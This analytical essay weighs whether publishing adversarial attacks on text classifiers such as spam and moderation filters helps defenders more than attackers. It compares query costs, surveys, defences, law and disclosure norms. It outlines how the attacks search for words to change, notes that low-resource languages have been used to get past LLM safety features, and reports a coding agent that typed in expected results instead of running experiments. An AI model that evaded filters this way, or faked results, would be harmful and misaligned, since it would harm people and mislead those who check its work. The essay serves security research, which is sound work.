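| PSO, which improves a whole group of altered texts together | 72 hours |
| Genetic attack, which combines and selects altered texts | 10 hours |
| PWWS | 3 hours |
| TextFooler | 2.5 hours |
| Maheshwary and colleagues' attack | 1 hour |

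A faster method can make an experiment practical for someone who would otherwise use PSO. Most researchers already had TextFooler, though, so it saves them an hour and a half.

Ghosh and Rusert's own experiments suggest that greedy selection was also accessible. They ran most of their attacks on Google Colab and Kaggle, online services that provide remote access to graphics cards. Each combination of attack, classifier and dataset took about 40 minutes.

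The time adds up when researchers compare many methods. Belde and colleagues' main results cover 264 such combinations at roughly 30 minutes each, or about 130 hours. If every run needed 15% fewer queries, and the time fell in proportion, they would save about 20 hours. Time was a more serious problem for Rusert with VertAttack, which uses greedy selection. He ran most of the attacks on ordinary processors instead of graphics cards and set a limit of one hour per text, counting attempts that ran over as failures.

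Access is thus a real benefit, but the figures mostly show that researchers can work faster. They don't show that many people were unable to do the research before.

### Do the benefits outweigh the harms?

Rusert writes in *VertAttack* that he believes the benefits outweigh any risks, and Ghosh and Rusert say much the same of BinarySelect. Neither paper estimates the benefits or the harms. One can defend this omission by arguing that any figure would be a guess, since nobody knows how many attackers would use the method or how many defences it might inspire.

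But Ghosh and Rusert could have used the data in their tables to estimate how much an attacker would save. For word replacement on long reviews, the result supports them, since the saving per success at the best settings was only 2% in one test and 13% in another.

Another of their experiments supports them less. They attacked a classifier that reads single characters, using one-sentence film reviews and replacing letters with accented versions, as VIPER does. Dividing the average number of queries by the success rate gives the following costs:

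| Letters the attack may change | Greedy: queries per success | BinarySelect: queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 244 | 89 |
| 15 | 170 | 91 |
| 30 | 163 | 108 |
| 50 | 166 | 128 |
| No limit | 184 | 197 |

With each method at its best setting, an attacker needs 163 queries per success with greedy selection and 89 with BinarySelect, which is 45% fewer. BinarySelect does well here because a sentence has many more letters than words, so testing every letter takes many queries, yet changing a few letters is often enough for the attack to succeed.

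The misuse Ghosh and Rusert name is harassment, and people who insult each other online tend to misspell a word rather than replace it. An attacker therefore saves the most queries in the experiment that most resembles this misuse. The danger may still be small, because Le and colleagues stopped most of VIPER's attacks by removing the accents, and a harasser who knows how to misspell an insult doesn't need to test each letter.

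Authors could make this argument in a few sentences of an ethics statement, by saying which attackers might benefit, by roughly how much, and what a service could do to stop them. Readers could then disagree with a particular step, which they can't do when authors say only that the benefits outweigh the harms.

### What researchers do, and what they might do

The most common precaution in these papers, which the ethics statements don't mention, is to test attacks on public data and on models the researchers run themselves. This protects people during the experiment, but not after publication. Maheshwary and colleagues, Ghosh and Rusert, Belde and colleagues, and Rusert all did this, so no spam reached anyone's inbox. Guo and colleagues also attacked GPT-4o, but with film and restaurant reviews, where a wrong label does no harm. Lent and colleagues praise a 2021 paper by Song and others for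 deliberately avoiding live systems.

Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers consider possible harm when they plan a study, and weigh the harm of doing it against the harm of not doing it. They want this reasoning in the main body of the paper, so that it can influence the choice of experiments rather than only justify them afterwards. For BinarySelect, this reasoning might have led Ghosh and Rusert to calculate the cost per successful attack, or to test whether a service could recognise the halved texts.

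Lent and colleagues also ask researchers to study more languages. English appears in 97% of the 80 papers, and only one paper deals with a language with very few resources, Tibetan. Attackers have used such languages to get round the safety features of large language models, so weaknesses in them can affect everyone. But publishing an attack on a poorly protected language may expose its speakers before anyone can help them, so Lent and colleagues urge researchers to involve those communities.

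Their third recommendation is that researchers should notify those responsible for a vulnerable system 60 to 90 days before publication, and say in the paper that they did so. Researchers should also release code that demonstrates the attack, where appropriate. If they withhold the code, they should explain why and consider whether to publish the attack at all.

Lent and colleagues argue that code should be released because criminals will always find time to rebuild an attack from its description, while defenders are short of time. By this reasoning, the papers without usable code, more than a third of the sample, put defenders at a disadvantage. The argument is convincing for skilled attackers who expect a large profit. It is weaker for spammers or harassers who can run a finished program but couldn't write one, because the code may be the only part of the paper they can use.

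It is hard to say how many researchers would accept such advice. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people who work on language processing about dual use, which it defines as malicious reuse, and received 48 responses. Lent and colleagues point out that only three respondents came from Asia and one from Africa, while most of the research in their own sample of 80 papers comes from Asia.

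Lent and colleagues also found that the checklist in *Thorny Roses* doesn't help with security research. One of its questions, for example, is whether somebody could use the work to harm or oppress people. The answer is nearly always yes for a paper about an attack, whether the attack saves a spammer 2% of the queries or 45%.

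## What do defenders gain from published attacks?

Researchers who publish an attack often say that publication will alert developers. An alert makes a filter safer only if the operator hears of the attack, judges it relevant, can test for it, has a remedy and applies it. If each of the five steps succeeded half the time, only one alert in 32 would change a filter. Nobody knows the real odds, but surveys of people who build machine-learning systems give some idea of which steps fail.

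### Do operators hear of attacks and take them seriously?

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, most of them in fields such as finance, health care and computer security. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning systems. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems. Ten said the attack that would hurt them most was poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data, and two said adversarial examples. One security analyst said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic" and was more worried about phishing and malware.

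Two years later, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. About 29% said they knew something about adversarial machine learning, and those with prior knowledge tended to rate attacks as more worrying. This gives the awareness argument some support, although people who already worry about attacks may be more likely to read about them.

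The warnings may also miss the people most likely to be concerned about them. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that concern about attacks was associated with an education in security but not with one in machine learning. They had only 12 participants, recruited around 2023, so a few different answers could have changed the result. If the result holds more widely, it is a problem for text attacks, because researchers mostly publish them at language-processing conferences, which security staff have little reason to follow. Kumar and colleagues suggested that researchers register new attacks in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques that security analysts already search.

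Knowing about attacks doesn't necessarily lead to action. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners how much access outsiders had to their data and models. Participants who knew about AI security gave outsiders about as much access as those who didn't. In the 2022 survey, organisations had more safeguards if someone had already got round their systems, if they expected someone to, or if they had more experience with AI. Operators may therefore learn more from being attacked than from reading a paper.

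Operators can't easily learn from attacks on other operators. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) note in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* that there are no practical standards for reporting and collecting AI security incidents. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists manipulated inputs among the incidents that lack clear methods of detection and repair. This strengthens the case for publication, since a paper may be the only warning an operator gets before its filter fails.

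### Which attacks are relevant?

Participants in the 2022 survey who thought evasion was irrelevant to them usually said that outsiders couldn't reach the input, that the attack didn't fit their application, or that nobody would bother. None of these reasons applies to a spam filter, which has to accept messages from strangers, some of whom make money when it fails. One participant had seen users try different comments to learn what set off the abuse and spam filters, then share the results.

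It is harder to say whether operators should care about an attack that merely saves queries. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked how many queries outsiders could send to the model:

| Queries allowed | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.6% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.5% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

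Eight of the eleven black-box attacks used for comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of participants set a limit in that range. Hybrid Select reduced the average number of queries for long film reviews from 425 to 362. This makes little difference to an operator that allows fewer than 100 queries or more than 1,000. It could matter to those in between whose limit is near these averages. An attack that works with ten queries, as SEP-Attack does, is relevant to many more operators, including those that allow a few dozen.

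The participants worked with various kinds of AI, including medical systems and cars, so the percentages may differ for text filters. An operator can still make the same comparison with its own limit.

### How many firms test for adversarial inputs?

These surveys don't give a reliable percentage. The most direct evidence comes from Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), who interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. Almost none had tested a model with adversarial inputs before release, or considered doing so, and none monitored a model for attacks. Their projects included sales forecasts and image classification, but none listed a spam or moderation filter. People who run such filters deal with hostile users every day, so they may test more.

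Some firms have defences they don't think of as security. A defence specific to machine learning came up in eight of the 15 interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), often as an ordinary part of how the system processed data. For example, a forum that removes odd characters to make its classifier more accurate also blocks some attacks. Nine of the 15 participants believed they already had techniques that worked as defences, but such a belief is weak evidence unless the techniques have been tested.

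Government surveys use broader questions. The *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), carried out for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), was based on interviews with 239 businesses that used AI. Of these, 40% had security practices specifically for AI, 47% had none and 13% were unsure. Among businesses that had or planned such practices, 27% named "firewalls for AI", the most common answer, while 29% couldn't say what the practices were. The published list of answers doesn't include testing a model with altered inputs.

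According to DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 24% of businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI had practices for managing its security risks. Unlike the earlier figure of 40%, this includes firms that had not yet started using AI, so the difference doesn't show a decline. The most common product in the 2024 survey was ChatGPT, so probably few of these businesses run a filter that strangers want to get past.

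### What a cheaper attack does for testing

To test a filter's robustness, an operator runs an attack on texts that the filter classifies correctly and records how often the verdict changes. Testing 1,000 long film reviews takes 425,000 model calls at 425 queries per review, and 63,000 fewer at 362 queries per review.

The value of this saving depends on the model's speed. A small classifier that handles 100 texts a second would finish in 60 minutes instead of 71. A language model that handles one text a second would need just over four days instead of nearly five. An operator that retrains the model and repeats the test every week would save about 3.3 million calls a year.

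Operators who own their filter have a better way to save queries, because they can calculate from its weights which words matter without deleting any. Query-efficient attacks are more useful to people who test a filter from outside, such as auditors, researchers or forums that rent their filter from another company and pay for each call.

An attack that uses fewer queries can also make a filter look safer than it is. An operator who tested ALBERT on film reviews with BinarySelect alone would measure its accuracy under attack as 15 points higher than one who used greedy selection. Using fewer queries helps testers only if the attack stays about as strong, as it did with the sentence variant of Hybrid Select.

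Shared toolkits probably help testers more than any single improvement in efficiency. TextAttack, the free library that Bethany and colleagues used, divides an attack into four parts: the goal, the permitted changes, the rules for preserving meaning and grammar, and the search method. It includes published attacks such as TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK, so a developer can run them on a classifier without programming them from the papers, or swap one part to see its effect. The library can also produce altered texts for retraining.

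An operator that tests its filter using one toolkit with fixed settings can compare this month's filter with last month's. It can't judge the filter against published results, because query counts for the same attack differ widely between papers. Kumar and colleagues recommend adding such tests to the automatic checks that developers run whenever they change a program. The operator could then hold back a new version if attacks succeed on it more often than on the old one.

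A good result means only that the filter resists the attacks in the toolkit. These attacks don't generate coded words such as "unalive", so the operator also needs examples of what its own users write.

### Retraining on altered texts

Defenders can use an attack most directly through adversarial training. The operator attacks the texts in the training set, gives each altered text that fools the classifier the label of the original, adds these examples to the training data and retrains the classifier. For example, if replacing "tedious" with "wearisome" in a negative review fooled the classifier, training on the altered review with its negative label teaches the classifier to treat the two words more alike.

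Attacking a whole training set to retrain a classifier takes far more queries than a test. For 25,000 long reviews, an attack that uses 425 queries per review would need about 10.6 million model calls, and one that uses 362 would need about 9.1 million. The retrained classifier has new weaknesses, so the operator may have to repeat the attack several times. A 15% reduction in queries therefore matters more here than in a single test, though an operator with access to the weights can again use a faster attack.

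Defenders benefit more on some kinds of text than on others. In Liu and colleagues' tests, retraining BERT lowered SEP-Attack's success rate by more than 25 points on news items, but by less than 14 on film reviews. The reviews are longer and give an attacker more words to change, which may be why retraining helped less.

Adversarial training can also teach the classifier errors, because some alterations make a true claim false. In Przybyła and colleagues' experiment, for example, one alteration changed the date of a film. Adding the altered claim to the training data with its old label would teach the classifier to accept the wrong date. An operator has to either check the meaning of thousands of texts or accept some wrong labels.

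Kakkad and colleagues describe adversarial training and several other defences as proven effective. Mink and colleagues are more cautious, noting that such defences work against known attacks with little or no loss of accuracy but fail when an attacker takes the defence into account. Much of the evidence for this comes from images. Still, SEP-Attack got past the retrained classifier on most film reviews, though it was not designed to do so, so the more cautious view seems right for text too.

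### Cleaning up the text

Normalisation converts a text to a standard form before the classifier reads it. A program can replace lookalike letters from other alphabets with ordinary ones, delete invisible characters, remove accents and correct spelling. Spelling correction, for example, changes "republikan" to "republican", a word in the classifier's vocabulary.

Normalisation works well against the changes it is designed for. Removing accents, for example, stopped most of VIPER's attacks in Le and colleagues' tests. Normalisation also takes much less computing than retraining a model. But it can remove differences that matter. In Spanish, "año" means year and "ano" means anus, so a filter that strips accents may flag a New Year's greeting as obscene.

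Normalisation does nothing against synonyms, because a synonym such as "wearisome" is already spelt correctly. It may also fail after a small change to the attack, as Rusert's defence against vertical words did when he added random letters. However, damaging the text that much may also make it too hard for people to read.

### Proving that no synonym works

A test can show that a filter is vulnerable, but it can't show that every attack would fail. Certified robustness can guarantee this for attacks that only swap words using a fixed list of substitutes. Consider a simple classifier that gives each word a score, adds the scores and labels a review negative if the total is above zero. The review "A tedious, dreary and pointless film" has six words, each with five possible substitutes. Counting the original, there are six options for each word, so the review has 6⁶, or 46,656, versions.

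The operator doesn't have to check them all. For every word, it looks up the lowest score among the original and its substitutes. Suppose the lowest scores for "tedious", "dreary" and "pointless" are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and those of the other three words add up to −0.4. The lowest possible total is then

0.1 + 0.8 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 1.4

This is above zero, so no combination of these substitutes can change the label, however many queries the attacker makes. The calculation needs only 36 word scores.

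The calculation is harder for neural networks because they don't simply add up scores. One method works out, layer by layer, the range of values that the substitutes can produce. These ranges usually become wider than necessary, so the method may fail to certify a text that is safe. Another method classifies many randomly altered versions of the text and uses statistics to show that their majority verdict can't change. This requires many model calls for every message, which is a serious expense for a mail service.

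Mink and colleagues point out that certified defences in general often reduce accuracy and add complexity, and may need larger models. For text, the guarantee also covers only swaps from a list of substitutes. It doesn't cover a misspelling, an added sentence or a complete rewrite by a language model. If the list contains words that change the meaning, the classifier may have to ignore a difference that matters.

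### Watching for the search

An operator can also try to stop the attacker's search by changing the system around the model. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) draws attention to such changes. Hiding the confidence scores is a simple example, but it stops only the attacks that need them.

Monitoring can catch hard-label attacks too. The service stores a short fingerprint of each recent text, calculated so that similar texts have similar fingerprints. When a new text arrives, the service counts how many close matches it rejected in the past day, including those from other accounts. If there are too many, it can restrict the accounts involved or refuse to judge further versions.

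Suppose the service treats two texts as near-identical if they share 90% of their words, and intervenes after 20 rejected versions. Greedy selection on a 200-word post deletes one word at a time, so every query counts as near-identical to the original. The service would intervene before the attacker had finished ranking the words or tried any synonyms.

BinarySelect would get further. It needs about 16 queries to find the first word, and the first six delete so much text that they don't count as near-identical to the original. The attacker would start trying synonyms after about ten matches and could try another ten before the service intervened, which might be enough for a post that depends on one word. SEP-Attack submits at most ten versions and would never reach the limit. A lower query count can weaken this defence, but only if it brings the attack close to the limit, so the difference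 between 425 and 362 queries would not matter.

Lowering the limit would catch more attacks but also more innocent people. Someone whose post disappears may change a few words and try again, and a club may send almost the same newsletter to hundreds of members. The service also has to store data about its users' messages. Researchers have tested this kind of monitoring mainly on image classifiers, where an attack often takes thousands of queries and legitimate users rarely submit almost the same picture twice. Error rates may therefore be higher for email and forum posts than in those tests.

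### From remedy to use: the case of Gmail

Operators often don't use the remedies that exist, and another paper about an attack does little to change that. Mink and colleagues found that companies had not made anyone clearly responsible for defending models, that machine-learning and security teams hardly talked to each other, and that developers lacked defences ready for use in a product. In 2020, only six of the 28 organisations in Kumar and colleagues' study were prepared to assign staff to the problem. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) argues that many of the barriers are social and cultural, because organisations reward small gains in performance and treat security as secondary.

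A defence that also improves performance has a better chance of being adopted, as happened with RETVec in Gmail's spam filter. Before a classifier can process a text, a vectoriser has to turn the words into numbers. Many vectorisers recognise only words or word fragments from a fixed list, so an unusual spelling can make a familiar word hard to recognise. Google's RETVec instead encodes the characters of each word and uses a small model to convert them into 256 numbers, according to *RETVec* (2023). TechRadar's *Google unveils new next generation security system* quotes Google's list of changes that the system is meant to withstand, including typing errors, inserted or deleted letters, lookalike characters and digits in place of letters. A word and its misspelling should therefore produce similar numbers.

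Google (2023) reported that replacing the old vectoriser in Gmail's spam classifier improved spam detection by 38% over the baseline and cut the false positive rate, the share of legitimate messages marked as spam, by 19.4%. The change also reduced the model's use of Google's specialised AI chips by 83%.

These are the company's own figures, and the 38% is ambiguous. It could mean that the classifier caught 38% more spam. In that case it must previously have caught less than 73%, because a 38% increase from 73% would exceed 100%. That is possible if the figure describes one classifier among several layers. The 38% could also mean fewer missed messages, so a filter that used to miss 100 would now miss 62. The fall in false positives is clearer, with 1,000 wrongly blocked messages becoming 806.

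Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* explains the upgrade as a response to tricks spammers were already using, such as lookalike letters, invisible characters and keyword stuffing. Google didn't need a research paper to learn about these tricks, because it could find them in its users' mail.

Research on attacks still seems to have helped. *RETVec* claims 10 to 15% more resilience to typing errors and adversarial attacks than popular alternatives, so its developers used attacks to measure progress. They can't have used BinarySelect or Hybrid Select, which appeared later, in 2024 and 2025. RETVec also isn't designed to recognise synonyms, the main subject of research on saving queries. Gmail is therefore good evidence that attacks are useful for testing, but weak evidence that publishing a more efficient attack leads an operator to act.

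RETVec's lower computing requirements may have mattered as much as its security. Adversarial training and certification increase the computation a filter needs, whereas RETVec reduced it and made the filter more accurate. A count of firms can also be misleading, because Gmail has more than a billion users and one change there protects more people than the same change at thousands of small companies. Many small operators rent their filters. Ten of the 28 organisations in the 2020 interviews relied on machine learning as a service, and one said it expected the provider to supply robust systems.

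### Does the law require testing?

A legal duty might lead practitioners to defend against attacks when published papers do not, because Mink and colleagues found that practitioners mostly learn what their projects, education and compliance rules require. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and, where appropriate, to include measures against adversarial examples. The high-risk list covers uses such as screening job applications, but not ordinary spam filters or social media moderation.

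The Act also requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it classifies as posing systemic risk. A forum that uses one of these models for moderation may benefit, but the model's developer doesn't have to test the forum's own rules or how the forum applies the model to posts.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires large social networks and other platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks that their services create, including how their moderation systems and deliberate manipulation affect those risks. They must then reduce the risks, and the law lists testing and adapting their algorithms as one way to do so. It doesn't specify a test with reworded posts or set a maximum success rate for attacks. These duties don't cover private email, so they don't require Google to test Gmail's spam filter.

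## When does publication favour defenders over attackers?

Operators rarely act on a published attack, but publication can still favour them if attackers gain even less from it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to compare the two gains. They consider only whether publishing a piece of research increases or reduces misuse, not its other benefits. By this test, saving a student two hours of computing counts in favour of publication only if the student then builds a defence.

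### What decides the balance

How much attackers gain from publication depends partly on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. The gain also depends on whether attackers can understand and apply the research. Publication may give little to a criminal group whose good programmers already know the method, or to a teenager with a grudge who cannot follow the paper. It helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use the research but would not have come up with it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

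How much publication helps defenders depends on how many more people start working on a defence, whether an effective defence is possible, and how hard it is to get that defence to everyone who needs it. A failure at any of these points can cancel the benefit.

A simple inequality shows how the factors combine. Suppose *A*₀ attackers would use a method without publication and *A*₁ would use it with publication, and the defences that publication prompts stop a share *r* of their attacks. If every attacker attacks equally often, publication reduces the number of successful attacks when

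*A*₁ · (1 − *r*) < *A*₀, or *r* > 1 − *A*₀/*A*₁

Here *r* is the share of systems that adopt the defence multiplied by the share of attacks it stops on those systems. Say 40 out of 100 attackers would find a software flaw by themselves, and publication tells the other 60. Publication then favours defenders only if *r* is above 60%. A patch that blocks every attack and reaches 80% of computers reduces the number of successful attackers from 40 to 20. If the same patch reaches only half the computers, the number rises from 40 to 50.

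### Why software flaws are a poor guide

AI researchers have borrowed much of their thinking about disclosure from computer security, where publishing a vulnerability often favours defenders. A typical software flaw is a mistake in one program. The vendor can correct it, which usually stops the attack completely, and automatic updates deliver the fix to millions of computers. Other people are looking for the same flaws, so keeping one secret protects users only for a while.

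Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers can't assume publication favours defenders. Some harmful uses of AI exploit people instead of programs. A convincing fake message, for example, exploits the reader's trust, and no vendor can fix that with a software update.

Quick patches aren't guaranteed in computer security either. *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, a blog post from the Austrian university JKU written from the defender's side, describes a consensus that researchers should publish after giving vendors reasonable time to patch. It treats hardware flaws separately because some can't be patched. For those, the delay gives time to find measures that make the flaw harder to exploit.

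Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* reports that people who hunt for bugs with language models now find the same ones almost simultaneously, and that one engineer who sorts incoming reports sees a wave of duplicates within days. A researcher using such tools also took only 30 minutes to build an attack on an already patched flaw. These are a few people's experiences, but if they are typical, language models have raised *A*₀ since 2020 and secrecy protects less than it did. Users also have less time to install a patch before somebody uses it to work out how to exploit the flaw.

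### The factors applied to BinarySelect

Counterfactual possession is high for BinarySelect, since attackers might well think of halving a text themselves. A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, might also suggest it. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026), researchers gave published algorithms to the agent Claude Code, and it repeatedly found ways to improve their performance. An attacker could start with the public code for greedy selection and ask an agent to reduce the number of queries. Attackers are less likely to think independently of a method like LBA, which combines a sampling technique with an estimate of the missing confidence scores.

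Publishing BinarySelect also helps few attackers. It helps those who have many different texts to get past a classifier that reveals its scores, and who can adapt a research program but wouldn't have thought of searching the text by halving it. It doesn't help spammers facing a filter that shows only labels, or harassers who would rather misspell a word.

Publication did attract more research, which can help defenders, but the follow-up described earlier, Hybrid Select, is a more efficient attack by one of the same authors. It may still help someone test a filter, but it does not itself defend against attacks.

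Whether an effective defence exists depends on the weakness. A classifier's sensitivity to wording has no complete remedy. Many models share it, and SEP-Attack still succeeded on most film reviews after retraining. The problem extends to models that search program code, where *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) found that attacks prepared on one model often work on others. The reason is unclear, but it may be overlapping training data, in which case an operator can't escape the weakness just by switching to another model trained on much the same data.

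But BinarySelect only reduced the number of queries needed to find that weakness, and an operator can obstruct the search without fixing the model, by hiding the scores or limiting queries. Spreading these measures is difficult because no vendor can send an update to every classifier built on BERT, so each operator has to change its own service. Google can do this once for all Gmail users, while a forum run by two volunteers may never do it.

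As a rough example of the inequality, suppose 90 of 100 interested attackers would have thought of halving anyway. Defences then need to stop more than 10% of the attacks for publication to help. If only one operator in 20 responds, and its measure stops half the attacks against it, *r* is 2.5% and publication raises the number of successful attackers from 90 to 97.5.

That overstates the harm of publishing, because the ten newcomers could have used greedy selection without BinarySelect. With BinarySelect, they would need only 2% or 13% fewer queries, judging by the two word-replacement tests on long reviews. The saving was 45% when the attack replaced letters, so publishing helps attackers more there, although removing accents stops most such attacks. BinarySelect changes little for either side, and a claim that its publication protects anybody needs more support than the paper provides.

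### A ready-made tool for one service

The answer changes if the researcher releases a finished program that gets messages past one named mail service's filter. The table compares the cases using invented numbers.

| What the researcher publishes | Attackers without publication | Attackers with publication | Attacks that defences must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | 40 | 100 | more than 60% |
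| A halving search | 90 | 100 | more than 10% |
| A program for one named service | 5 | 100 | more than 95% |

Few people would study a service closely enough to write a program that attacks it, but nearly anybody can run one that has been published. Publication therefore favours defenders only if defences can stop almost every attack. They can if the program relies on a particular leak, such as the scores that Proofpoint wrote into message headers, because the company can close the leak for all its customers. Publishing the program after the repair adds few successful attacks, but publishing it earlier gives attackers a working program until the company responds.

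If the program relies on the classifier's general sensitivity to wording, the company has no repair that stops 95% of attacks, and delaying publication doesn't help. The program should then stay private unless other operators would learn a great deal from it, which is unlikely when it works against only one service.

Once a mail provider knows that scores in email headers can help an attacker, it can check its own headers without needing a program aimed at Proofpoint. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise distinguish between publishing an insight and publishing code. Publishing code leaves the attacker with less work, and in this case it adds little for the defender.

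### Does secrecy disarm defenders?

People in computer security often publish a proof of concept, a working program that demonstrates a flaw. Douglas McKee, a director at the security company Rapid7, defends the practice in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. He argues that capable attackers, especially those working for governments, will write their own program if a flaw is valuable enough. If researchers keep theirs private, only defenders go without one, and they can't test whether their monitoring would detect an attack. With a public program, they can run that test and have a language model write detection rules within seconds. Rapid7 has a commercial interest in the question, but McKee's argument doesn't depend on it.

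McKee's own opening example shows the danger. In December 2025, attackers used a public proof of concept for React2Shell, a flaw in software that runs many websites, and targeted more than 50 organisations within hours. McKee accepts that unskilled attackers can run code they don't understand and that releasing it makes exploitation more likely. But he thinks capable attackers with exclusive knowledge are worse.

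Which side is right therefore depends largely on who does most of the damage. McKee has a strong case where a few skilled groups cause it, as in espionage. But online harassment comes from many people with little technical skill. If they couldn't have built a tool themselves and no remedy exists, publication gives them a new capability, while defenders learn only that they are vulnerable.

The same arguments came up in 2019 over OpenAI's language model GPT-2. In February, OpenAI announced the model but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages, and the full model in November. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, was among the critics of the staged release, who argued that secrecy hinders defenders more than attackers.

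Results from Grover, a model that researchers in Seattle built to write and detect fake news, supported the critics. Grover recognised its own articles with 92% accuracy, while the best other detectors reached 73%. Access to the model that wrote the fake news therefore made it easier to catch. OpenAI had withheld the full GPT-2 for six months when, in August, two computer scientists from Brown University published the first equivalent, which they had built with about $50,000 worth of computing.

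Those six months affected access only for people who couldn't spend $50,000, probably including most spammers and most academics who wanted to build detectors. Grover's result suggests that the academics lost something useful. Withholding BinarySelect would take much less from defenders, since they can already test a filter with TextAttack, and greedy selection is the stronger attack for the same number of changed words.

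### When the defender reveals its defences

Operators also have to decide what to disclose about their models. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) studied whether revealing that a model has a defence harms its operator. They tested nine transfer attacks on image classifiers, using 181 models in all. The target may be defended (for example, by adversarial training) or undefended, and so may the substitute model on which the attacker prepares the image.

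On average, attacks worked better when the substitute matched the target in this respect. The table shows the share of ImageNet pictures that the target got wrong under VNI-FGSM, one of the attacks. Without any attack, the defended targets got 28.34% wrong.

| The attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

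Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a zero-sum game. If the operator keeps its choice secret, both sides choose without knowing the other's choice, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. The operator should then use an undefended model about 22% of the time, so that the attacker can't predict its choice, and the error rate averages 36.07%. If the operator reveals its choice, the attacker moves second, which makes it a Stackelberg game. The operator then does best by always using a defended model, the attacker picks a defended substitute, and the error rate is 36.41%.

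Transparency thus leaves the operator 0.34 percentage points worse off in this example. It left the operator worse off in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the loss was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10, the other collection.

These losses are small, and they depend on what the operator reveals. In the model, the operator tells the attacker whether the target is defended. It could instead announce only the odds, 22% undefended and 78% defended, without losing anything, because in a game of this kind the best odds work even against an opponent who knows them.

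The study concerns the disclosure of defences, and its game includes no decision about publishing an attack. But the paper itself gives attackers a useful tip, which is to use a defended substitute. Earlier tests had used only undefended ones. On CIFAR-10, the best attack added 4.61 points to the error rate of defended targets with an undefended substitute, and 17.19 points with a defended one. By these figures, the tip helps an attacker about 12 times as much as the most damaging announcement in the study. It also helps defenders, because the earlier tests had made their models look safer than they were.

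Fenaux and colleagues left out attacks that query the target because they think operators can mostly counter them by limiting queries. That is reasonable for an attack that needs hundreds of queries per text. A hard-label attack that needs ten or twenty could stay below many limits, so publishing one would weaken this defence more than publishing another method that needs 300.

### What is withheld code worth?

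Some researchers publish an attack but withhold the code. *Vulnerable Code Search* does this to reduce the risk of misuse and invites other researchers to ask for details. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a review of 54 papers on language-model agents that carry out cyberattacks, found that 27 withheld their code or prompts and that this was their only concrete countermeasure. Only 44% of those 27 acknowledged that the work could be misused, compared with 70% of the papers that released everything, so withholding isn't a reliable sign that authors have thought about the risk.

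Withholding code protects people only as long as attackers can't easily rebuild it from the paper. In 2025, rebuilding it still seemed difficult for a machine. *PaperBench* (Starace et al., 2025) tested whether coding agents could reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. The best agent scored 21.0%, below doctoral researchers who attempted some of the same papers. The agents were better at writing code than at running the experiments or matching the results.

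By August 2026, *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) had reported a score of 73.7% on a version of the test that grades only the code, with the original authors' code blocked. This score isn't directly comparable with the 21.0%, which also covered running the experiments and matching the results. Hu and colleagues warn that a rebuilt program can run and produce plausible results while leaving out an essential part of the method. Papers often omit details taken from standard software or earlier projects, and the agent has to guess these or look for them elsewhere.

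Hans and Bilionis (2026) had more complete success in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*. In 12 runs on four papers, agents without access to the authors' code matched all 158 results they set out to reproduce. However, the agents chose both the results and the rules for accepting a match, and the numerical agreement varied between runs. The four papers date from 2016 to 2023, so the agents may also have seen related code in training.

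Recent papers on language processing, which include most text attacks, appear to be harder for AI agents to reproduce. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) gave agents an hour on one-seventh of a powerful graphics card to reproduce single figures from 100 papers. Among the machine-learning papers, agents scored lower on newer ones, and lowest on those about language processing and language models. In some runs the agent typed in the expected result instead of carrying out the experiment. Falck and colleagues suspect that newer papers are harder partly because agents saw less about them in training, and partly because their experiments need more computing. The second reason hardly applies to BinarySelect, whose main experiments took about 40 minutes each.

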